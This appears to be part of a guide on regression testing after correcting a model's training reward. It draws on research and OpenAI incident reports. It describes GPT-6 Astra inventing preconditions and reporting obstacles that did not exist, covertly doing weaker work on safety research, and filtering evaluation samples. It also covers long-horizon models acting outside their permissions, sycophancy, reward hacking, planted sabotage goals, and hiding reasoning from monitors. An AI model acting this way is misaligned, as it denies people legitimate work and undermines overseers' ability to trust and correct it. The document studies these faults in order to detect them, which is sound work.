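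A more demanding experiment changes what the model believes its grader wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles and papers. In one set, graders reward a feature, such as a particular way of writing a code loop, while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite. The other set reverses these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature. If the copy that believes graders like the feature uses it in 80% of programs, and the other copy uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points.

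To validate the measure, researchers applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to exploit its graders. The gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap also generally grew across checkpoints from a training run of o3 that targeted capabilities. The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. Whether the late checkpoint kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed graders reward, while the early checkpoint's behaviour depended on this much less.

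The developer can use this experiment to test an apparent gain in honesty. If the corrected policy stays honest when it believes graders reward finishing the task by any means, the gain is less likely to depend on being graded. A large gap suggests the gain may disappear when the model thinks nobody is scoring it. The method needs two extra fine-tuning runs for each version, and the invented documents could change other behaviour, so it is better for testing a few important behaviours than for running the whole suite.

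A developer can also plant a fault in a model, apply the correction, and check whether the test suite detects any of the fault that remains. Apollo Research describes how researchers trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor and then gave it the anti-scheming training. The training largely suppressed the hidden goal, but further probing still found cases where the model pursued it.

Later training can also undo part of a real improvement. When the researchers gave the corrected o4-mini more capability training, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%. That was still far below the original 8.7%, but a developer who continues training after the model passes the test suite needs to run the suite again.

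These checks apply to ordinary corrections too, since Højmark and colleagues found that even coding style can depend on what a model believes graders reward. For the length correction, the developer can compare the average length of the new policy's answers in tests and in real conversations on similar topics. If answers average 200 words in tests and 320 in real conversations, the policy may have learned to be brief mainly where it expects a grader.

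## Finding changes that no test was written for

The tests so far measure only what someone thought to measure. After the length correction, the retrained policy might also stop giving dates or start addressing users by name, and none of the planned tests would detect it. Model diffing searches for differences between two versions of a model without specifying in advance what to look for. Some methods compare only the versions' written outputs, while others compare their token probabilities or internal states.

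### A language model that reads paired responses

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only the responses:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts.
2. A language model reads each pair of responses and lists the differences.
3. Software groups similar differences, and a language model sums up each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables".
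4. Each hypothesis names the version that shows the behaviour in most of the group's examples.

The hypotheses then need checking on fresh prompts, because a pattern in one set of responses may be due to chance. Kempf and colleagues generated theirs from 1,000 prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, and checked them on 500 others. For each fresh pair, a judge model labels the behaviour as stronger in one version, stronger in the other, or absent from both. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge labels the behaviour as stronger in either version. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the hypothesis named the version with the stronger behaviour.

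It helps to keep how often a hypothesis applies separate from how often it is right, because different combinations can give the same net difference. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right describes a rare but dependable change, and its net difference is 10 points. The net difference is also 10 points for a hypothesis that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time, which is little better than guessing.

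In one trial, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that the copy gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 fresh prompts (3.4%). In another trial, they compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found formatting changes that Google had not documented. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%.

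Kempf and colleagues compared this method with one based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state down into a few active features from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A separate "reader" model processes both versions' responses, and the method picks out the features that are active much more often for one version. The two methods did about equally well on accuracy, frequency and how interesting the hypotheses were, but the language model's hypotheses were more general. For example, it reported more tables in the Gemini preview, where the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the language model reported that the fine-tuned Qwen's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original. The study compared only methods that work from outputs, so it doesn't show that a language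 model reading the responses does as well as a method with access to the versions' own internal states.

Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts could reveal this assumption, and even those rarely did. Both methods instead reported that the model's responses were shorter, less detailed and occasionally broken, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning.

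Any method based on reading a thousand responses can miss rare behaviour. If it takes five similar differences to form a group, a new behaviour that appears in 1% of responses will form one about 97% of the time, while one that appears in 0.1% will do so about 0.4% of the time.

False alarms are easier to deal with. Suppose a hypothesis applies to 20 of the fresh pairs and predicts the right version in 15. A hypothesis no better than chance would do that well about 2% of the time, but among 20 such hypotheses, the chance that at least one does is 34%. The developer should therefore check the hypotheses that pass on another fresh set. Running the whole method on two sets of responses from the old version also helps, because it shows how many hypotheses appear when nothing has changed.

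For the length correction, many of the hypotheses will be that the new answers are shorter. To find other changes, the developer can sample several responses per prompt from each version and compare pairs of similar length. This leaves out prompts where the two versions' response lengths no longer overlap, so the developer still needs a sample of pairs that aren't matched by length.

### Comparing token probabilities

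A habit can become more likely without appearing in any sampled response. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a score called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method of the same name that directly compares the logits of two versions of a model. Both versions process the same ordinary web pages without generating any text.

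1. At each position, subtract the old version's logit for every token from the new version's.
2. Record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, by default over the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts.
4. Read the 100 tokens that appear most often.

This covers only 30,000 positions per version, so it takes little computing. It requires access to the logits and, in its present form, two models that tokenize text the same way, as a policy and its retrained successor normally do.

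Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a Llama model with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which it had also been trained to hide. A single pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even when it is unsuitable. The tokens it found depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced colour words, which matched a belief about Spanish responses, and maths problems produced "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

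The lists are also noisy. Of the first 52 tokens from the web pages, 16 are digits or common words such as "for" and "with". Even a relevant token reveals only a topic, not a behaviour. The researchers could match "aluminum" and "copper" to a planted belief about atomic numbers because they knew which beliefs had been planted. An auditor who didn't know would have had to guess what the model did with metals.

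Another limitation is that a token can rank high even if it remains rare. Within one context, the change in a token's logit equals the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every token. That logarithm is 4.6 for a token that rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, but only 0.47 for one that rises from 50% to 80%. The first change therefore ranks far higher, although it may never show in a response and the second would be obvious to every user.

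A length correction mainly affects where an answer ends, so it might be hard to detect in the first 30 tokens of a web page. The developer can use the old policy's own answers as the reference text and include their final positions.

### Comparing internal features

Crosscoders apply the idea of a sparse autoencoder to two models at once. A single dictionary of features has to reconstruct both models' internal states on the same text, and a feature that helps to reconstruct only one model's states is a possible difference between them. In a standard crosscoder, the developer calculates

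share for model A = size of the feature in A / (size in A + size in B)

A share of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, and a share near 1 means it belongs almost entirely to A. But training favours shared features, because they reduce the reconstruction error for both models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) therefore uses a crosscoder that reserves part of its dictionary for each model. In a simulation with known differences, this crosscoder found more of them than a standard one did, but it usually raised more false alarms.

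The researchers trained their crosscoders on 100 million matched pairs of internal states. A language model then described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and flagged features that sounded harmful. The researchers tested each flagged feature by steering (strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes) to see whether the behaviour changed as expected from its description.

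Researchers who compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model found a feature they hadn't been looking for, which controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Comparing Qwen and Llama revealed a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

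Most of the features assigned to a single model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. This is partly because the design reserves 5% of the 131,072 features for each model, about 13,100 in total, however similar the two models are. The number of features assigned to one model therefore doesn't measure how much has changed. The results also varied between training runs. Across three random seeds, the feature for agreement with the Party appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism appeared twice.

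Collecting the internal states took three high-end GPUs about a day, and training each crosscoder took one GPU another day. Describing the features took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. By comparison, reading 1,000 pairs of responses and checking 20 hypotheses on 500 fresh pairs takes about 11,000 queries.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. They did not test this, and their method had trouble in preliminary experiments that compared a base model with its fine-tuned version. Comparing a policy with its retrained successor is closer to that case than to comparing Qwen with Llama. Earlier studies used crosscoders successfully on fine-tuned models, so the difficulty may not be general.

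For most corrections, it makes sense to start with the language-model reader and add Diff Mining, because neither needs many resources. A crosscoder is easier to justify when a developer suspects that a model behaves differently in situations the prompts don't cover, or wants to explain a change that another method found.

### A verbal habit that outlived its reward

OpenAI used none of these methods to discover that its models were mentioning goblins more often. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look especially alarming at the time.

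A test set of ordinary size would have missed it. Suppose the word had gone from 0.04% of responses to 0.11%, a rise of 175%. In 1,000 responses from each version, the expected count would rise from 0.4 to 1.1. In a million responses from each, it would rise from 400 to 1,100, a difference of about 18 standard errors, which would stand out even if the developer compared every word in the language. Counting words in real traffic is a crude form of model diffing, but it works better for a habit like this one than closely reading a few hundred pairs of responses.

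OpenAI found the source after GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase. The optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. Researchers then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward stood out because it favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of datasets.

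A reward with no preference would favour outputs with words like "goblin" in about half the datasets by chance. OpenAI did not give the number of datasets. The smallest number that fits the reported percentage is 21, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 5 about 3% of the time. An audit that checks many rewards and many words will find some such splits by chance, so it should confirm each suspected preference with matched pairs. For example, replacing "goblin" with "glitch" and scoring the output again would show whether the reward favours the word itself or the playful style around it.

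OpenAI attributes the spread beyond the Nerdy prompt to transfer from that training, and points out that reusing model outputs can reinforce such a habit. Some of the policy's answers become training examples for a later model. Suppose half of that model's examples come from a policy that uses the word "goblin" in 2% of its answers, and the other half come from people who use it in 0.1% of theirs. About 1% of the examples then contain the word, ten times the human rate, before that model is trained on any reward.

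A habit can survive the removal of its reward. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins dropped in GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. It was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding product, a prompt instruction against mentioning them. Users can remove that instruction, so a test run only with it in place would measure the instruction's effect, not whether the model still has the habit.

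A developer who corrects a reward therefore has to trace where the policy's outputs have gone since the fault began and test every model that learned from them, including models still in training. The previous version may be a poor baseline. If both versions have the habit, comparing them will show no change, so the developer should include a version from before the fault.

Cleaning the data is itself a correction that can cause regressions. OpenAI's search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A filter that removed every example mentioning an animal would also remove useful ones.

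### Weaker work on safety research

GPT-6 Astra had a more serious fault, and again its users noticed first. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings, the first signs came on 20 August 2026. Researchers found that Astra added unnecessary preconditions to safety and alignment work, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. Transformer reported around the September launch that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was underperforming on safety tasks it didn't like. OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November.

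To test the suspicion, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. The tasks in each pair differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap.

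The pairing was essential because a score of 10% alone would only have suggested that the tasks were hard. The design applies the matched pair from reward-model testing to whole tasks. It compares two conditions within one model, then compares the gap between them with the same gap in an older model.

Open refusals explain only a small part of the gap, as IT之家's figures show:

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
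|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning stated a decision to hide the withholding of help | 4.7 points |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubt is related to the weaker work, but it doesn't prove that doubt caused it. Some tasks may be both harder and more likely to raise doubts, and removing those runs changes which tasks remain in the comparison.

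OpenAI also examined its employees' everyday use of Codex. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. thezvi quotes OpenAI's warning that these figures may be a lower bound. In most of the sessions that had first worried staff, the reasoning contained no obvious decision to do this, and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

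Detecting a difference between 0.11% and 0.25% four times out of five takes about 14,400 requests of each kind. Detecting a difference between 10% and 16% equally often takes about 490 checklist items of each kind, or more if items from the same task tend to pass or fail together. OpenAI's suspicion came from everyday use, but the paired tasks could test it with far less data.

The gap was close to zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end. OpenAI examined several possible causes:

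- One grader used in reinforcement learning scored quietly reduced help above both an open refusal and complete work in certain tests. The Russian business outlet Инк also reports that the grader preferred covert refusal to open refusal. OpenAI could not establish that it caused the behaviour.
- Training on one fine-tuning dataset made the model more likely to invent limits on its permissions and to stop work on safety grounds. Further experiments did not show that this dataset could explain the behaviour alone.
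- Subtracting that dataset's effect from the final model's weights raised completion on the safety tasks and removed the gap. This is not how OpenAI normally trains models, and the subtraction might weaken caution from any source, so it doesn't identify the cause either.
- Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

The mechanism is still unknown, though OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or strategically obstruct safety research, but it can't rule out motives that never appear in the written reasoning.

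The grader's behaviour shows a risk in correcting excessive refusals. If the corrected reward penalises open refusals but doesn't check how much work the policy has done, the policy can improve its score by doing part of the task and not disclosing that the rest is unfinished. The refusal rate would fall, so the correction would look successful. The accounts don't show that this happened to Astra. Before retraining, a developer can test for it by giving the reward model three responses to the same request (complete work, an open refusal, and partial work presented as complete) and checking that the partial work never ranks first.

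This kind of fault can also damage the tests. In some documented cases, Astra filtered samples out of a safety evaluation without clearly explaining why. A developer who has a language model build or run regression tests should therefore compare the number of test items before and after the model's work, and have a different model repeat part of it.

### Failures that appeared only in internal use

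Some behaviour takes hours to develop, so short tests miss it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI first gave a limited group of staff monitored access. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it and sometimes acted outside its permitted environment. Individual steps could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. The existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures.

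OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training this skill kept the model within its instructions for longer. It added a monitor that reviewed whole sessions and could pause them. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

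OpenAI acknowledges that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original failure. The developer should therefore replay the old version several times to find out how often the fault returns. If it returns in only 30% of replays, one clean run of the new version is weak evidence of a fix, because an unfixed version would pass 70% of the time. An unfixed version would pass ten replays in a row only about 3% of the time.

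Limited use reveals more failures when there is more of it and when people watch it more closely. Suppose 500 employees each run four long sessions a day for ten days, for a total of 20,000 sessions. A failure that happens once in 5,000 sessions has a 98% chance of occurring at least once. But if staff and monitors recognise only one such failure in four, the chance that anyone finds it drops to 63%.

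Staff's own work affects which faults they find. OpenAI's researchers were well placed to notice a model's weak work on safety research, a task that most customers would never have given it. Employees are less likely to notice a fault that affects schoolchildren or speakers of Hindi, so the group needs people who use the model in other ways. Testers also need somewhere to report vague impressions, such as the unease that some expert testers felt about GPT-4o before the release of the update that made it flatter users.

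### Turning a discovery into a permanent test

A report from a user or a diffing method becomes useful for later corrections once someone has turned it into a test with a fixed measure and a limit. The new test has to fail on the version with the fault and pass on one without it. It also needs cases on which the behaviour should stay as it is. The three OpenAI discoveries could lead to tests like these:

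| Discovery | Permanent test | Cases that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words | Count the words in a large sample of responses, with and without each personality prompt | Fantasy stories and questions about animals |
| Covertly weaker work | Compare completed work on tasks that differ only in their framing | Open refusals of requests that the model should refuse |
| Unauthorised actions in long runs | Give the model long tasks that it cannot finish within its permissions | Long tasks that it can finish within them |

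The first test should also look for words outside the original list, because the next tic will probably be different. The second test's tasks need new names and documents from time to time, or later models may learn to recognise them. OpenAI is developing new evaluations and monitors for covert underperformance.

OpenAI found that improving results on the tests it built from incidents also made the model safer in real use. Once developers train on an incident, though, they should test the fix on variants of that incident kept out of training.

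OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, built from an earlier incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what the user authorised. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Yet Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations. A model can therefore pass a test built from one incident and still fail in related ways in situations the test doesn't resemble.

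Developers should keep a copy of each faulty version for as long as they use the test it led to. Later changes to graders, tools or prompts could stop a test from detecting the fault it was written for. If a new model scores zero, rerunning the test on the faulty version will show whether the test still works.

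## Deciding whether to release, hold or roll back

By this stage the developer knows that the retrained policy pads its answers less, and usually knows of a few things it does worse. The developer can release it, hold it for more work or, if it is already in use, roll back to the previous version.

### Limits that block release and losses that can be traded

A blocking limit stops the release whatever the other results are. A tradeable loss counts against the new version, but a gain elsewhere can make up for it. For the length correction, the rules and some illustrative results might look like this:

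| Measure | Rule | Change in points, with 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with needless padding | Must fall by at least 10 points | −18 (−21 to −15) | Met |
| Harmful requests refused | Blocking: must fall by less than 2 points | −0.4 (−1.3 to +0.5) | Met |
| Reports that leave out part of the work | Blocking: must rise by less than 1 point | +0.6 (−0.2 to +1.4) | Hold |
| Maths problems solved | Tradeable: may fall by up to 3 points | −1.2 (−2.0 to −0.4) | Owner weighs it against the gain |

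The result for incomplete reports misses its non-inferiority margin, so the developer holds the release and collects more data. If the estimate stays at 0.6, the interval has to shrink from ±0.8 to less than ±0.4 to meet the margin, which takes more than four times as many tasks.

Combining everything into one weighted score would remove this protection. Even if a point of incomplete reports counted ten times as much as a point of padding, the 18-point drop in padding would offset a 1.8-point rise in incomplete reports, nearly twice the limit.

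A team can sort the measures by whether users can see the fault each one tracks and recover from it. Someone who gets an answer without a table can ask for one, but someone who reads a report that leaves out a failed test has no reason to ask about it.

A developer can also measure a serious fault without letting it block a release. In April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination and deception, but it used those tests more to track overall progress than to block launches.

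### Setting the rules before the results

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* describes setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific mitigations at each one, and being prepared to pause if those mitigations are not in place. It focuses on dangerous capabilities, but the same approach suits regressions.

Suppose a correction's true loss equals the margin, so it has a 5% chance of passing. After it fails, the team might try a different grader, drop some ambiguous prompts, or pool the slice with a neighbouring one. Each choice could be reasonable, but accepting the best of four analyses raises the chance of a false pass to as much as 19%. The team also has more reason to look for a favourable analysis by then, because it has paid for the retraining and may have planned a launch date.

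Rules written in advance can include a default for unexpected faults, such as holding the release for any unlisted regression until someone outside the team has decided whether to proceed.

The same default can cover unexplained results. Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI's tests showed the model giving more overconfident answers and pretending to be human more often, alongside large improvements in other kinds of dishonesty. OpenAI suspected that false positives in the test might explain the increases, and planned to investigate. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate such a flaw has to assume the worst case until it does. This is a sensible default for a measure that can block release, because otherwise an unreliable test would make release easier.

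Someone still needs the authority to override the rules, because a limit can be badly chosen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, divides this authority. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. Under that document, the advisory group may review these decisions but is not required to.

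A smaller version of this would work for an ordinary correction. Any named tester could hold a release, and only one named person outside the team could lift the hold, giving reasons in writing. Those written reasons would make it possible to check later how often lifting a hold was a mistake.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's post-mortem on the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering describes how these decisions can go wrong. OpenAI's regular updates combined many small changes that it had tested separately. This one changed how the model used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

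The model began to flatter users, validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this explanation an early assessment, and its post-mortem reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

Thumbs ratings may favour agreement because the person who rates the answer is always the one who wrote the prompt. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. Lambert also infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and that the policy easily exploited it.

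Before OpenAI launched the update, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they had no measurement to support this, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. Lambert estimates that the company had hundreds of signals to check, and argues that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over an impression.

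The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Some of the tests in the earlier sections would probably have caught the fault, and others would not:

| Test | Would it have caught the fault? |
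|---|---|
| Maths and coding tests | No. A model can flatter users and still solve the problems. |
| Safety tests with malicious users | No. The harm came from agreeing with ordinary users. |
| Each change tested alone | Probably not. Each one had looked beneficial. |
| A larger trial with the same user ratings | No. It would have measured the approval that the new reward encouraged. |
| A sycophancy test using wrong answers to factual questions | Perhaps. Much of the fault concerned feelings and decisions. |
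| A sycophancy test that included anger, doubts and impulsive plans | Very probably, if a failure blocked release. |
| Matched pairs for flattery, scored with all the rewards combined | Probably, if the pairs resembled the new model's answers. |
| A language model comparing old and new responses | Probably. Users noticed the change within days. |

The user trial is the easiest of these to misread. It measured the wrong thing, so a bigger sample would only have made the apparent improvement look more certain. OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Following users for several weeks might have shown the harm, but only if the developer also measured something other than satisfaction.

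OpenAI has since committed to treating personality, deception and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgment and user trials look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. These rules would have given the testers' doubts more weight. Vague impressions can be wrong, though, so a tester who raises a doubt should help turn it into a comparison of old and new responses for others to judge blind.

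A developer can also prepare for a rollback. This requires keeping the old version available with its system prompt and checking that it still works with product features added since. The developer should decide in advance which signals in live use will trigger the rollback.

### Tracing a regression among merged changes

A simple calculation shows how two changes can each look harmless and do damage together. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in half its answers. The primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. At β = 0.1, the optimal policies are:

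| Rewards used in training | Reward advantage of flattery | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | −1.0 | 0.005% |
| Primary and first new reward | −0.4 | 1.8% |
| Primary and second new reward | −0.4 | 1.8% |
| All three | +0.2 | 88% |

The two new rewards can outweigh the primary one only when combined. The standard first step in finding the cause is to remove one change at a time from the merged version and retrain. Removing either new reward cuts the rate from 88% to 1.8%, so each appears responsible for about 86 points of an 88-point increase. Adding each one alone to the old version suggests the opposite, because neither raises the rate by more than 1.8 points. The developer has to run both tests to see that the fault occurs only when the two rewards are present together.

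Removing one change at a time can also make harmful changes look harmless. If two new rewards each favoured flattery by 1.2 points, either alone would produce a flattery rate of 88%, and both together would produce a rate of nearly 100%. Removing one would only lower the rate to 88%, and the developer might conclude that the cause lay elsewhere.

Training every combination avoids these mistakes, but the number of runs doubles with each added change. Three changes take 8 runs, five take 32 and ten take 1,024. For five changes, a well-chosen set of 16 runs can separate the effect of each change and the interaction between each pair, provided that interactions among three or more changes are negligible.

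A full set of runs also lets the developer use every run to estimate each change's average effect. With three changes, the developer compares the four runs that include a given change with the four that don't. If the runs vary independently by the same amount, this estimate has half the standard error of a comparison between two runs.

When there are many changes, the developer can start by testing half of them at a time. If one of 16 changes causes the fault, four rounds of testing will find it. If the fault needs two changes and they fall in different halves, it won't appear when either half is tested alone. The developer then knows to look for a combination.

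When the changes are to rewards that training adds together, much of this work needs no retraining. The developer scores each response once with every reward, then calculates the total for any combination. In the flattery example, the flattering answer's advantage changes from −0.4 to +0.2, which the developer would see immediately in matched pairs. This method doesn't cover changes to the training examples or to product features such as memory. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect, so a developer would have to test the same policy with memory on and off.

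The retrained versions should all start from the same checkpoint. Continuing to train the faulty model without the suspect reward tests whether the fault can be undone, not what caused it. If adding the suspected cause to the old version reproduces the fault, that is good confirmation.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision in September 2026, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It did better than earlier models, however, on "laziness", or stopping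 before a task is finished.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and continuing to work when a task runs into obstacles, but nobody has shown that training against laziness caused the other faults. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what caused the regression. The faults could have come from a reward for persistence, an unrelated change in the same version, or greater capability.

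Some of the increase could come from the model taking more steps. Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance of exceeding its authority at each step. If it gives up after 20 steps, about 10% of its runs will contain a violation. If it keeps going for 50 steps, about 22% will, even though its chance of a violation at each step is the same. The longer runs still do more harm, but the remedy might be different. A developer could report violations both per run and per step, then train versions from one checkpoint with different amounts of the persistence reward. If violations per step rose with the amount of that reward, that would be evidence for the link.

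The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra applied only to that model and its public release. OpenAI released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and later compared GPT-6.2 Sol with it. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets an extremely high bar for release to users. A model held back from the public can still do damage when staff use it, and they may also use it to write code or training data for its successors.

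### When the repair needs a repair

According to Engadget, OpenAI intended to keep GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later models and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This would be another correction, and rewarding a model for staying within scope could teach it to ask permission for every small step or to stop early, which would bring the laziness back. The tests for this correction should therefore include tasks where the model ought to continue without asking.

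OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression testing of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that the company had found in earlier rounds of testing, and against new automated attacks. When OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before releasing them in November.

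A stricter boundary can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Suppose the old model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 5% of similar harmless ones, and the new model refuses 90% and 5%. Under the signal-detection model from earlier, lowering the new model's threshold until it again refuses 95% of harmful requests raises its refusal rate on the harmless ones from 5% to 10%.

The model refuses fewer of these harmless requests if the stricter boundary applies to fewer people. OpenAI had already trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company could make it more conservative for users flagged as potentially high risk. If a developer flags 2% of the people who send these requests, and each person sends the same number, the stricter boundary raises the overall refusal rate from 5% to 5.1%. But the protection then depends on the developer flagging the right people.

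OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of poor reporting, but released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it omitted known obstacles from its reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The regression may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have judged this kind of omission less serious. Readers can't tell which without knowing the size of each regression and the limits OpenAI applied.

When a repair fails, the developer should usually return to the last sound checkpoint and retrain with a revised correction, instead of adding a second correction to the damaged model. The developer should run the full set of tests on each new candidate, since a repair aimed at refusals can also change the model's honesty or the length of its responses. They should also compare each candidate with the version from before the first correction. If five successive versions each lose 1.5 points, each is within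 a 2-point margin of its predecessor, but the last is 7.5 points below the original.

The developer should also decide in advance how many repairs to try. Each attempt reuses the test sets, and after two or three failures the old version may be the better choice, even with its padding.

### Models already trained on a faulty signal

A developer may discover that a training signal is faulty only after several models trained on it are in use. Correcting the signal doesn't change those models, and rolling back may only restore an older model with the same fault. The developer then has to estimate how much the faulty signal changed the models in use.

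In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought of several released models during parts of their training, despite its policy against grading reasoning. A new automated scan found the problem in models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write before answering, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. If a grader lowers the reward for incriminating thoughts, a model may learn to leave them out while still misbehaving. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

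*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines that finding. Redwood saw an early draft, and OpenAI added information in response to its questions. The review covers two main lines of evidence: access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that test, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.

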